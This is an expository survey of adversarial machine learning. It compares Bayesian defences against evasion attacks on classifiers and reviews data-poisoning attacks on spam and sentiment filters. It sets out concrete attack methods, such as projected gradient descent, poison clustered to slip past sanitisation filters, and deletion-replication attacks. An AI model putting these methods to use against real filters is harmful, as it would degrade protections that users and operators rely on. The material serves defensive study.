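If a spammer can add only one word to a message, the filter has few possible originals to consider. There are many more when an attacker can change several features. Gallego and colleagues studied such a case in the 2020 version of their paper. They described programs by 76 binary features, each recording whether some property was present, and trained a classifier on 80% of the programs to tell four classes apart. They then attacked the other 20% and had the classifier label them as if they were unaltered.

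| Features the attacker may change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| One | 53% |
| Two | 51% |
| Three | 45% |
| Four | 42% |

The classifier loses 16 points to the first change and only 11 to the next three together. The form of the classifier helps explain this. Multinomial regression scores each class by adding a fixed weight for every feature that is present, then picks the class with the highest score. Changing one feature therefore shifts the true class's lead over another class by a fixed amount, and a sensible attacker starts with the feature that reduces it most.

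Suppose the attacker's three best changes cut the classifier's lead by 3, 1.5 and 1. The first change overturns every correct decision with a lead below 3. The second adds only those with leads between 3 and 4.5, and the third those between 4.5 and 5.5. The measured losses do not shrink steadily, since the third change causes a larger loss than the second. The loss depends on how many programs have leads in each range as well as on the width of the range.

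### Sampling the possible originals

The spam filter ACRA lists every message that could have become the one it received. If an attacker may change any one of 76 features, a program has 77 possible originals, counting itself. If he may change up to four, it has about 1.36 million, and the defender would have to work out what he would do with each. Gallego and colleagues sample the originals instead, using a method known as approximate Bayesian computation:

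1. Draw a program x from the distribution of clean programs.
2. Draw the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs from the distributions that express the defender's uncertainty about them, and find the altered program he would send.
3. Keep x if that altered program is close enough to x′, the program actually received. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until there are enough originals, average their class probabilities p(y | x), and choose the label with the highest expected utility.

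An original often survives step 3 if it is common among clean programs and the attacker would often turn it into something like x′. Bayes' rule multiplies these two factors, so the procedure gives each original roughly its proper weight. The defender needs a way to simulate the attack, but not a formula for p(x′ | x). She also has to decide how close to x′ a simulated result must be, because a strict limit discards nearly all her draws and a loose one admits programs that could not have become x′.

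Step 4 averages p(y | x), so, like the general formula, it leaves out any information that the alteration itself gives about the class. A defender could avoid this by drawing labelled programs in step 1, simulating an attack that depends on the label, and counting the labels of the programs she keeps.

In a separate run with one changed feature, the ordinary classifier's accuracy was 68% on clean programs and 52% on altered ones. The aware classifier reached 66% on the altered ones. Of the 16 points lost, the attack therefore accounts for 2 and unawareness for 14. This result strongly supports awareness, but only for one changed feature. Gallego and colleagues give no aware accuracy for two, three or four changes, where each program could have come from more possible originals. They also give none for clean programs, so the experiment cannot show how much accuracy the defence loses when there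 is no attack.

### Defending at use or in training

In the same 2020 paper, an attack on images of handwritten digits cut a neural network's accuracy from 99% to 62%. Sampling is harder for images than for programs. A digit in the usual test collection has 784 pixels, each of which can take many shades of grey, so a simulated attack on a randomly drawn image hardly ever produces an image close to the one received. The 2024 journal version, *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, therefore recommends sampling for smaller problems and moves the defence into training for large ones.

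*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) puts both approaches into one notation and proves that they are different. Let θ be the classifier's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The Bayesian defender keeps a probability distribution over θ given the data D, p(θ | D), instead of choosing a single value.

Defence at use: p(y | x′, D) = Σ p(θ | D) p(x | x′, θ) p(y | x, θ), summed over every θ and every original x

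Defence in training: p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) Π Σ p(x′ | xᵢ, θ) p(yᵢ | x′, θ), with a product over the training examples i and a sum over the attacked versions x′ of each

In the first formula, the defender trains on clean data. When an input arrives, she infers which original inputs could have produced it and averages the predictions for them. This formula assumes that she learns almost nothing about θ from a single received input. In the second, she simulates attacks on her training examples and looks for parameters that let the classifier label the attacked versions correctly. She then feeds x′ directly into the classifier without trying to recover x.

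The predictions differ because the formulas rest on different assumptions about what the label depends on. In defence at use, it depends on the original input, which the attacker has hidden, while in defence in training it depends on the attacked version. Arce and colleagues prove the difference using a model that predicts a number. In a constructed example, y is 2x plus noise of variance 1, x has mean 0 and variance 1, and a crude attacker adds noise of variance 1 to x. The defender has plenty of clean data and receives x′ = 2.

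Half the variance of x′ comes from the attacker's noise, so defence at use estimates x at about 1 and predicts y = 2. The variance of this prediction is 3 because x is uncertain. Defence in training fits clean pairs as though their labels came from noisy inputs. This gives a slope of about 1.34 instead of 2, a prediction of 2.7, and a variance of only 1. Defence at use gives the right answer for this attacker. The two formulas agree only when the defender can work out x exactly from x′.

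In practice, Arce and colleagues simplify the training formula by replacing the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms. In the example, this changes the slope to 1 and the prediction to 2, the same values as with defence at use, but the stated variance is still too small. The simplified method is ordinary training on simulated attacks with their true labels. A flexible enough classifier trained this way on enough examples would learn the true p(y | x′) and match the aware defender, provided that the simulated attacks were like the real ones.

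Adversarial training, the best-known defence for neural networks, is an extreme case of the second formula. It replaces the distribution over attacks with the worst attack within the perturbation budget, and the distribution over θ with a single best estimate.

### The digits again, with stronger attacks

Arce and colleagues tested these defences on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They limited the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes to 2, which allows a change of 1 in each of four pixels, or of about 0.07 in each of the 784. The main attack, projected gradient descent, calculates which small change to the pixels would increase the network's error fastest, takes a step in that direction, and returns to the nearest permitted image if the step exceeds the limit. The attacker knows the target network.

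The table gives accuracies under four attacks: one that takes a single step, one that takes 50 steps, one that divides 50 steps between causing errors and raising the network's uncertainty, and one that targets only its uncertainty. "Learned attacks" come from a second neural network that trains alongside the classifier to damage it.

| Defence | Clean | One step | 50 steps | Errors and uncertainty | Uncertainty only |
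|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 53% | 89% |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% | 87% | 94% |
| Training on one-step attacks, half the images clean | 96% | 81% | 67% | 84% | 93% |
| Training on one-step attacks only | 84% | 72% | 58% | 73% | 83% |
| Training on learned attacks, half the images clean | 96% | 81% | 60% | 83% | 93% |
| Training on learned attacks only | 59% | 54% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
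| At use, fixed parameters | 87% | 80% | 77% | 85% | 86% |
| At use, adapting parameters | 89% | 83% | 81% | 84% | 88% |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% | 60% | 79% |

An attack can damage an undefended network more than the fall from 99% to 62% in the older experiment suggests. Here, 50 steps reduce accuracy to 6%, which is worse than guessing among ten digits. A defended network can stay well above 62%, since the best defence keeps accuracy at 81%. If that defence stands in for the aware defender, 15 points of the 90-point loss are due to the attack and 75 to unawareness. If the mixture of attacks is used instead, the split is 26 and 64. Both splits are rough because the attacker tailors the changes to each network, so each defender receives different images.

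Conventional adversarial training scored a surprisingly low 14%. This is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because the version tested here trained on one-step attacks, whereas the usual method searches for the worst attack within the budget. The comparison with the defence in the third row, which scored 67%, is more informative. That defence also used one-step attacks and half clean images, and differed mainly in adding random noise to the attacks.

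#### What defence at use gets wrong

Defence at use has the highest accuracy against the 50-step attack, but its probabilities are poor. To make the defence workable, Arce and colleagues took 100 training images as the candidate originals and weighted each by the probability that the attack would have turned it into the image received. The adapting version also gives more weight to values of θ that make the received image more probable. The true original of a new image is not among the 100, so the defence has to rely on similar images.

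One measure of the damage is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true digit. Lower is better, and a classifier that gave every digit 10% would score 2.30. On clean images, the undefended network scores 0.12 and the network trained on a mixture of attacks scores 0.22. The defence applied at use scores 3.46 with adapting parameters and 10.18 with fixed ones, although it labels nearly nine images in ten correctly.

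Arce and colleagues attribute the adapting defence's lower accuracy on clean images to oversmoothing, meaning that it averages over too many originals. That can't be the whole explanation, because spreading the probability too evenly would not push the average loss above 2.30. The defence must sometimes give the true digit almost no probability, perhaps because nearly all the weight falls on one or two candidate originals that show a different digit. This may not matter to a defender who only needs labels, but one who uses the probabilities to decide which cases a person should check would be better off with the mixture, which has a loss of 2.88 under the 50-step attack, compared with 4.10 for the adapting defence.

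Defending through training also makes classification faster than defending at classification time. The ordinary network classifies one digit in 1.6 milliseconds, while the adapting defence takes almost 2.5 seconds, even with so few candidates. Training on the mixture takes about twice as long per batch of images as ordinary training, but it does not slow classification. For data with few features, defending at classification time is only about five times slower than ordinary prediction, so it remains an option.

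### What awareness costs when no attack comes

Preparing a classifier for attacks may make it less accurate on clean inputs. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean data. In the digit experiment, this loss ranged from 0 to 37 points, depending on what the defender assumed.

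The largest losses come from assuming that every input is attacked. The two networks that saw no clean images in training lost 12 and 37 points, while the same defences lost none when half the training images were clean. The mixture avoids the loss in the same way, because in 40% of its simulated cases the attacker does nothing and the image changes only by random noise. The mixture's one-point gain over the undefended network is too small to count as an improvement.

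Whether a defence is worth its loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks occur. The adapting defence loses 7 points on clean images and gains 75 under the 50-step attack, so under 0-1 utility it is worth using once more than about 8.5% of images are attacked. Training only on learned attacks loses 37 points and gains 41, which raises that threshold to about 47%. The mixture loses no accuracy on clean images. It is 11 points less accurate than the adapting defence on attacked images, but it is still the better choice unless more than about 42% of images are attacked.

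A defender with the right attack model, including this share, would lose nothing on average, though she might still lose something on clean inputs. The losses in the experiment are large because the attack model wrongly leaves out the possibility of no attack.

### When the attack is not the one expected

The mixture's results also show the effect of a milder mistake. Its simulated attacks took a single step with a budget of 1, half the budget of the attacks it later faced. It scored 86% against one-step attacks with the larger budget and 70% against the 50-step attack. The defender was wrong about both the size and the method of the attack, but still did far better than with no defence. Arce and colleagues argue that training on a distribution of attacks protects against kinds of attack absent from training. The figures support this for attacks that resemble one another, since all those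 tested follow the network's gradient and obey the same kind of budget. They provide little evidence about other attacks, such as rotating the digit or covering part of it.

Their experiments in predicting numbers give a less favourable example. They measured the typical error (root mean squared error) on three data sets, two of which show the contrast, Wine (wine quality scores) and California (house prices). The attack again takes 50 steps with a budget of 2.

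| Defence | Wine, clean | Wine, attacked | California, clean | California, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 0.74 | 1.09 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Training on learned attacks, half the data clean | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| At use, adapting parameters | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

On the wine data, any of these defences is much better than none. On the California data, the mixture makes predictions worse both with and without the attack. Defending with learned attacks raises the clean error by more than half and reduces the attacked error by only 0.02. A defender who expected this plain attack, which targets only the prediction, would have done about as well to ignore it. The defences do better on California when the attacker targets uncertainty as well as the prediction. Defending with learned attacks then reduces the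 error from 0.76 to 0.46.

For one family of methods, Campi and colleagues show how a designer can assess a model's exposure to attack before choosing a defence. Their predictor returns a band of values, and it fails under attack if any change the attacker is allowed to make can move a data point outside the band. They derive upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure from the training data alone, without knowing the distribution. The bounds hold even if the designer prepared for weaker attacks or for none, which means an unaware defender's model can be assessed before anyone attacks it. The designer still has to specify which changes to allow for, so the bounds do not cover attacks she has not imagined.

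### Whether reported uncertainty protects an unaware defender

A Bayesian classifier reports a probability for each class, and its predictions should be less certain for inputs unlike its training data. A defender who has never thought about attacks might therefore gain some protection by setting aside every input with an uncertain prediction. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested attacks designed for an ordinary network and found Bayesian networks considerably more robust to them. They concluded that the Bayesian networks' uncertainty could give warning of malicious activity, but an attacker who knows that the target is Bayesian can design more effective attacks.

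Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) attacked the Bayesian networks directly in *Attacking Bayes*. Fairly simple attacks changed the labels the networks assigned and also prevented the use of uncertainty to detect altered inputs. The attacks worked even on networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method for estimating the distribution over θ. Feng and colleagues also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier work that had claimed Bayesian networks were inherently robust.

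In their 2025 paper on evasion, Arce and colleagues went further and attacked the uncertainty itself. They trained a small Bayesian network only on MNIST digits, then tested it on a mixture of digits and letters. They measured its uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p ln p over the ten digits. A network that assigns one digit a probability of 99% and divides the rest equally among the others has an entropy of 0.08, and one that assigns every digit 10% has an entropy of 2.30. Without an attack, digits mostly had low entropy and letters high entropy, so a defender could discard most letters by keeping only the inputs with the lowest entropy.

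The attacks raised the entropy of digits and lowered that of letters. With a budget of 0.5, a quarter of that in the other digit experiment, they almost removed the difference between the two groups. Accuracy on the inputs the defender kept fell sharply, whatever share she kept. Raising the entropy, which makes her discard genuine digits (an availability violation), was easier than lowering it, which gets letters past her check (an integrity violation).

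The entropy check fails because the unaware defender computes the entropy from the same mistaken probabilities that determine the label. The defender cannot tell from these probabilities whether someone altered the input. An attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects the probabilities can adjust the entropy as well as the most probable label.

Arce and colleagues note that attacks that alter inputs to raise a model's uncertainty are unlikely to work on a simple linear model with 1,000 training examples and two independent features, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, which changing the features does not affect. The attacker could raise the uncertainty by moving inputs away from the training data if there were only ten examples, or if there were 1,000 but the two features were strongly correlated.

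Incomplete knowledge hinders an attacker to varying degrees. In another experiment, a winery misreports the measured properties of its wine to raise a Bayesian network's estimate of the wine's value from about 1.4 to 3. Not knowing the network's architecture made almost no difference. The winery missed its target by 0.73 when it had a third of the training data, and by 1.36 when it had only the seven least informative of the eleven properties. The last attack achieved little, since an honest report gives an estimate only about 1.6 from the target, though Arce and colleagues call the attack reasonably effective. In the linear model, an attacker who knew neither the defender's training data nor her prior found no way to raise her uncertainty with any budget tried.

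## Spam and sentiment classifiers trained on poisoned data

An attacker who can add to a classifier's training data can make it misclassify items he sends later, without altering those items. Spam filters are vulnerable to this attack whenever they learn from mail from strangers.

Much of the research on such attacks concerns linear classifiers. With two classes, such a classifier adds up weighted features to get a single score, much as the malware classifier did for each of its classes, and picks the class by whether the score is above or below zero. The support vector machine (SVM), a widely used linear classifier, chooses its weights by minimising the hinge loss:

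loss = max(0, 1 − y × score)

Here y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A record adds no loss if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. Otherwise the loss is proportional to the shortfall. The SVM also penalises large weights, a form of regularisation.

### A problem with two levels

Suppose the attacker adds a set P of poisoned records to the clean data D. He and the learner then solve different problems:

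Attacker: choose P to maximise the error of θ̂ on clean test data

Learner: θ̂ = the weights θ that minimise the average loss on D′ plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², where D′ is D and P together

Attackers can't judge a candidate P without knowing which weights the learner would fit to it, so their optimization problem contains the learner's. Solving the whole problem exactly is intractable, so attackers usually improve P in small steps. They start with mislabelled records and calculate how small changes to each record's features would affect the fitted weights and, through them, the loss on test data. They then change the features in the direction that most increases that loss, refit the classifier, and repeat.

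*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the result with two features and 25 training records per class. The positive class is centred on (1.5, 0) and the negative class on (−1.5, 0), with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. The attacker may add one record anywhere in a square from −4 to 4 on both features. The most damaging record lies on the edge of the square and moves the boundary between the classes considerably.

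The size of the effect is easy to calculate for an idealised sample whose averages and variances match these values exactly. In this example, the learner minimises the squared difference between score and label, without regularisation, and the attacker labels his records positive.

| Added to 50 clean records | Rotation of the boundary | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0° | 2.6% |
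| One record at (−1.5, 0) | 0° | 2.7% |
| One record at (−4, 4) | 28° | 4.4% |
| Three records at (−1.5, 0) | 0° | 3.1% |
| Three records at (−4, 4) | 43° | 8.1% |

A record at (−1.5, 0) is a typical negative record with the wrong label, and it shifts the boundary slightly without rotating it. A record at (−4, 4) increases the error much more, mainly because of its second feature. A record at (−4, 0) would raise the error only to 2.8%. The second feature is unrelated to the class, so its weight should be zero. But the clean records vary little along that feature, so the learner can give it a positive weight to fit the poisoned record better while only slightly increasing the loss on the clean records.

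### Random and chosen label errors

An attacker who can change labels but not write his own records can still do more damage than the same number of accidental errors, because he chooses which labels to change. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) compares chosen flips with accidental errors on SVMs. The table gives the rise in error, in percentage points, when 30% of the training labels are wrong. The chosen flips come from an attack that searches for the changes that tilt the boundary most.

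| Data set | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | almost none | 33 |
| Acoustic | 5 | 35 |
| OMNeT (simulated radio traffic) | 6 | 35 |
| Seismic | 10 | 33 |
| Ijcnn1 | 16 | 39 |
| Splice | 18 | 27 |

Unlike the effects of chosen flips, many of the effects of random flips cancel out, as sampling errors do. The size of the difference varies, and on Splice random flips do two-thirds as much damage as chosen ones.

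Weerasinghe and colleagues also flipped the labels of the records nearest the decision boundary. On four of the six data sets, this did less damage than flipping labels at random, averaged over flip rates from 0 to 30%. A classifier is already least sure of the labels near the boundary. Flipping the labels furthest from the boundary did much more damage than either method.

### Three per cent poison in spam and film reviews

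A defender who suspects poisoning can look for suspicious records and remove them before training. Researchers call this data sanitisation. It worked well in early tests, but the attackers in those tests had usually not planned for it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five common filters:

| Filter | Records it removes |
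|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Those far from the average of their class along the line that joins the two class averages |
| Loss | Those that a classifier trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | Those that lie far outside the main directions in which the data vary |
| Nearest neighbour | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and had it remove 5% of the records in each class. They counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error substantially whichever filter the defender used.

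The attacker could add poisoned records numbering up to 3% of the clean training records. For the Enron spam collection, 3% is about 124 poisoned messages added to 4,137 clean ones, or 2.9% of the combined set. The attacker chose both the features and the labels of these messages. For the IMDB film reviews, which the classifier sorts into favourable and unfavourable, 3% is 750 poisoned reviews added to 25,000 clean ones.

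| Data set | Clean training records | Features | Clean error | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Images of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |

The last column gives the error under the filter that limited the damage most. For the two text collections, this is the error from the strongest of three attacks. For the images, it is the error from the only one of those attacks that Koh and colleagues report. In a further test on all ten handwritten digits, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

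Koh and colleagues suspect that the text classifiers are easier to poison because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate, but leave the question open. The result for the images agrees with earlier work by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, who proved limits on the damage an attacker can do against the L2 and slab filters. Those limits were low for both image sets at small poisoning rates, but too high to be useful for Enron and IMDB.

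These are worst cases because the attacker knew the clean training data, the learning method and even the test messages, which he used to choose among candidate attacks. Koh and colleagues defend this by arguing that security should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. A real spammer would know less and probably do less damage.

#### Why so few messages do so much

On Enron, adding 3% poisoned data raises the error by about 21 percentage points. Koh and colleagues note that this could not happen to a learner that minimised the number of mistakes on its training data. Such a learner would make an extra mistake on a clean message only if doing so avoided one on a poisoned message, so the 124 poisoned messages could cause at most 124 extra mistakes among the 4,137 clean training messages, or 3%.

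Finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard, so learners minimise a substitute such as the hinge loss, which has no upper limit. A message that scores 20 on the wrong side of zero adds a loss of 21, as much as 21 messages exactly on the boundary. The learner will misclassify many clean messages by a small margin to avoid misclassifying one poisoned message by a large one. Koh and colleagues consider the L2 filter essential for this reason. It limits how far out a record may lie, and therefore how large the record's loss can be. Without such a limit, an attacker could change the classifier as much as he liked.

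In the Enron experiment, stronger regularisation generally made poisoning more damaging when the defender used the L2 filter, even though it limits the influence of any single record. A heavily regularised classifier is less able to fit the few poisoned messages and the clean ones at the same time, so it loses more accuracy on the clean messages when it fits the poisoned ones.

### How the attack stays inside the filters

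The filters removed 5% of the records in each class, or about 213 Enron messages in all. That would have been enough to remove all 124 poisoned messages, but the filters ranked too many clean messages as more suspicious than the poisoned ones.

The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to evade. It treats a record as normal if five others lie close to it, so the attacker places at least six poisoned records together to make each look normal. Clusters also help against the SVD and loss filters, because both calculate what is normal from the poisoned data. A large enough cluster can create one of the main directions in which the data vary, and fitting many records in one place lowers a classifier's training loss more than fitting a single stray one.

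Koh and colleagues prove that clustering the poisoned records does not weaken the attack. For an SVM with two classes, the attacker can replace any set of poisoned records with copies of two, one per class. A poisoned record affects the SVM's weights only if its score falls short of the required margin, and its effect is then proportional to its features. Ten such records with the same label therefore have the same total effect as ten copies of their average. The average also passes the filter if the permitted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The proof treats this region as fixed, although in practice it shifts a little with the poisoned data.

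The L2 and slab filters are harder to distort, because 3% of the data can't move a class average very far. The attacker instead looks for the most damaging records within the filter's limits. In text, word counts must be whole numbers, and rounding them can push a record over the limit. Koh and colleagues therefore apply the limit to the expected distance after rounding, and use each rounded record two or three times to keep the poison clustered.

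The loss filter poses a different problem, since what it removes depends on the classifier that the poisoned data produce. The attacker gets round this by starting from the end:

1. He chooses a set of bad weights that the learner might plausibly arrive at. He finds them by training a classifier on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of some test messages.
2. He looks for poisoned records that would lead the learner to these weights, or close to them.
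3. He considers only records that a classifier with these weights would fit well.

If the attack works, the classifier ends up near the chosen weights and the poisoned records have a low loss, so the loss filter does not remove them. Fixing the weights in advance also removes the inner level of the two-level problem, which makes the attack much faster to compute. One version took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on Enron, while the step-by-step method took 286 minutes.

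On the Enron spam dataset, the loss filter held the error to 10.0% when the attacker did not choose target weights in advance. Choosing them raised the error to 23.7% for the same type of attack.

The attacker can also be mistaken about the defender. When Koh and colleagues changed the defender's loss function, or trained the defender's model on only one pass over the data, the attacks still worked against four of the filters. But the loss filter reduced the damage significantly, because the classifier no longer learned the parameters the attacker had planned for. They advise attackers to leave a safety margin for such differences, so the defender can't count on this advantage lasting.

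### Expecting the wrong kind of poison

The defender in these experiments knows that poisoning is possible and acts on it, but her decision still doesn't match the attack she faces. Filtering amounts to using a crude attack model in which a record is likely to be poisoned if it looks unusual and unlikely to be otherwise. Koh and colleagues point out that outlier detection suits anomalies that arise independently, for example from faulty equipment. It is less suited to poisoning because an attacker coordinates his records.

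The same kind of filter works well when the attacker behaves as its designers assumed. Paudice and colleagues poisoned a linear classifier trained on 200 Spambase emails and did not try to hide the poison. Adding 40 poisoned emails, which they call 20%, raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%. Filters based on outlier detection brought it back to between 11.1% and 13.7%. With the best filter, the attack caused no loss, so the whole loss without a filter came from the defender not knowing about the attack, as in the poisoned bell-curve example.

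However, this defender had unusually good information, because Paudice and colleagues built the filters from another 200 emails that the attacker could not tamper with. They describe the trusted data as a small fraction that someone could check by hand, but this experiment used as many trusted emails as training emails. The defender could have trained her classifier on the 200 trusted, labelled emails alone. Paudice and colleagues also report that their filters cannot effectively stop label flipping, because a genuine email with a false label does not look unusual enough for the filters to detect.

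#### No filter, an unsuitable filter and a suitable one

In *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2022) compared how several defenders handled mislabelled mail, using the same data for each. They trained an SVM on 8,651 legitimate messages and 8,835 spam messages from a 2005 collection. The attacker then added up to another 6,000 randomly chosen legitimate messages labelled as spam.

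Li and colleagues' own filter looks for messages that would fit better under another label. It describes each class as a mixture of several types of message and chooses the number of types with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = (number of parameters) × ½ ln(number of messages) − ln(likelihood of the data)

A lower BIC is better. With 22,486 messages, an extra parameter lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 5. The filter then takes each type in turn and tries moving its messages to whichever other type, in any class, explains them best. It makes the move that lowers the BIC most, then repeats the process until no move lowers it. Finally, it removes the messages that have moved to another class.

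Li and colleagues compared this with three other defences. An older filter also uses mixtures and the BIC, but was designed for a defender who knows that one particular class is clean. Li and colleagues withheld that information and applied the filter to each class in turn. A nearest-neighbour method gives each message the most common label among the ten messages closest to it. Gradient shaping limits how much any one message can change the classifier during training, without removing any messages.

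| SVM error, by number of legitimate messages labelled as spam | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.8% | 11.3% | 17.9% | 22.7% |
| Filter designed for one known clean class | 4.2% | 5.7% | 14.8% | 39.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 10.0% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 20.4% |
| Gradient shaping | 3.6% | 6.3% | 9.8% | 29.6% |
| Mixture filter for all classes | 3.2% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

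With 5,000 poisoned messages, the undefended SVM loses 17.9 percentage points of accuracy. If we count a defender using the mixture filter for all classes as the aware defender, the attack accounts for 1.3 of these points and unawareness for 16.6. A defender using the older filter ends up about 34 points less accurate than the aware defender, about twice the gap for a defender who does nothing.

The filters' detection rates help explain this. The older filter removes 20% of the poisoned messages but also 36% of the genuine ones, or more than six genuine messages for every poisoned one. This raises the poisoned share of the training data from 22% to about 27%. More than a third of the messages labelled as spam are now legitimate, and much of the real legitimate mail seems to belong to this class when a filter uses it as its reference. The mixture filter for all classes removes 90% of the poisoned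 messages and 9% of the genuine ones, which cuts the poisoned share to about 3%.

The nearest-neighbour method detects 65% of the poisoned messages but also wrongly flags 18% of the genuine ones. If Li and colleagues relabelled the flagged messages, as the method prescribes, about 3,100 genuine messages received a false label and about 3,200 poisoned ones received a correct one, so the number of wrong labels hardly changed. The method also raises the error from 4.8% to 10.0% when there is no attack, which is a drawback to using it as a precaution.

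The unsuitable defences still help when little of the training data is poisoned. The older filter halves the error with 1,000 poisoned messages and does serious harm only at high poisoning rates, so a defender who had tested it against a mild attack would have had good reason to trust it.

The mixture filter's success also depended on the attacker, who used real messages, chose them at random, and did not know of any defence. He supplied messages typical of another class, which the filter is designed to find. Li and colleagues argue that in principle the filter can defend against any attack that aims to raise the overall error. Koh and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, since an attacker who knew the filter could look for damaging messages that fit the class he assigns them to.

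#### When the right assumption does not help

Defences also fail for reasons other than wrong assumptions. Weerasinghe and colleagues tested LN-SVM, a variant of the SVM designed for labels that are each wrong independently with the same probability, here set at 15%. They also tested their own defence, K-LID-SVM, which compares each record's position among records of its own class with its position among those of the other class, and gives less weight to records that resemble attacked ones. The table gives the error averaged over flip rates from 0 to 30%.

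| Data set | Random flips: no defence | Random flips: LN-SVM | Chosen flips: no defence | Chosen flips: LN-SVM | Chosen flips: K-LID-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.6% | 5.2% | 17.1% | 17.0% | 6.6% |
| Acoustic | 27.8% | 28.6% | 43.9% | 43.0% | 40.7% |
| Ijcnn1 | 16.8% | 19.6% | 32.6% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| Seismic | 25.5% | 37.0% | 33.9% | 46.2% | 30.3% |
| Splice | 24.8% | 30.4% | 30.5% | 43.3% | 26.6% |
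| OMNeT | 29.2% | 31.1% | 42.8% | 33.4% | 37.7% |

LN-SVM does clearly worse than no defence on three data sets when the attacker chooses which labels to flip. Its assumption that errors are random can't be the main reason, because it also does worse than no defence on all six data sets when the errors are random. The fixed rate of 15% may be part of the reason, since the true rate varied. The method also spreads influence over all records, good and bad, which may suit these data poorly. Some of its figures need caution, because Weerasinghe and colleagues print identical averages for MNIST and OMNeT under another chosen-flip attack.

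On every data set in the table, K-LID-SVM does better than no defence, but Weerasinghe and colleagues gave it the distributions of its measure for attacked and untouched records. A real defender would have to estimate these, for example by simulating an attack on her own data. Even with this information, K-LID-SVM did worse on OMNeT than a standard SVM variant with a squared loss, which uses no information about the attack and had an average error of 22.8%.

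### Neural networks

Most of these experiments, which date from 2018 to 2022, tested linear classifiers that count words. Li and colleagues also poisoned the training data of a small recurrent neural network, which reads the words of a message in order. It usually lost less accuracy than the linear classifiers. With 1,000 legitimate messages labelled as spam, its accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for the SVM and 4.4 for logistic regression. With 5,000, its accuracy fell by 14.7 points, compared with 17.9 for the SVM and 18.1 for logistic regression.

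The network's advantage was not consistent. When the attacker mislabelled 1,000 messages of each class, the network lost 8.4 points and logistic regression 7.7. With 5,000 poisoned messages, the network's accuracy fell to 81.6%. The mixture filter brought it back to 94.7%, helping the network about as much as it helped the others. Random mislabelling is a weak attack, so these figures give little indication of how the network would fare against carefully chosen poison.

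Koh and colleagues suggest why carefully chosen poison might be less reliable against neural networks. Their attacks rely on the learner finding the weights with the lowest possible training loss, which the attacker can predict. Training a network usually ends at one of many good solutions, depending partly on its random starting weights, so poison that works against a network trained from one starting point may fail against the same network trained from another. But a single poisoned record might also leave the network stuck at a very bad solution, which is not a risk with an SVM.

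## Bayesian decisions changed by deleting or repeating records

An attacker can mislead a learner by deleting some genuine records and repeating others, without false labels or invented messages. Filters that look for unusual records then find little, because the deleted records are gone and the repeated ones are real observations with their original labels.

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, describe such an attack on what they call an oblivious Bayesian, an analyst whose model makes no allowance for an attacker. Each record dᵢ has a whole-number weight wᵢ. The weight is 0 if the attacker deletes the record, 1 if he leaves it alone, and k if he leaves k copies of it in the data. The analyst applies Bayes' rule to whatever she receives, so she computes a weighted posterior:

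p_w(θ) ∝ p(θ) × Π p(dᵢ | θ)^wᵢ

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters and p(θ) for her prior, the probabilities she gave them before seeing any data. If every weight is 1, the result is the clean posterior. The attacker works within two limits:

Σ |wᵢ − 1| ≤ B and wᵢ ≤ L for every record

The attacker has a combined budget B for deletions and extra copies, and L caps the number of copies of any one record. With L = 1, the attacker can only delete records.

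### Five missing successes

Suppose a regulator will approve a treatment if the posterior mean of its success rate θ exceeds one half. She starts from a uniform prior, and the treatment succeeds in 52 of 100 trials. The posterior mean is (52 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 0.520, so she approves. If an attacker deletes five of the successes, she sees 47 successes in 95 trials. The mean is then 48/97 = 0.495, and she rejects. Four deletions would also be enough, because they bring the mean to exactly one half and she approves only if it is higher.

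A regulator who knows that 100 trials took place would notice that five are missing. The attacker can avoid this by deleting three successes and repeating three failures. The regulator then sees 49 successes in 100 trials, and the mean is 0.490.

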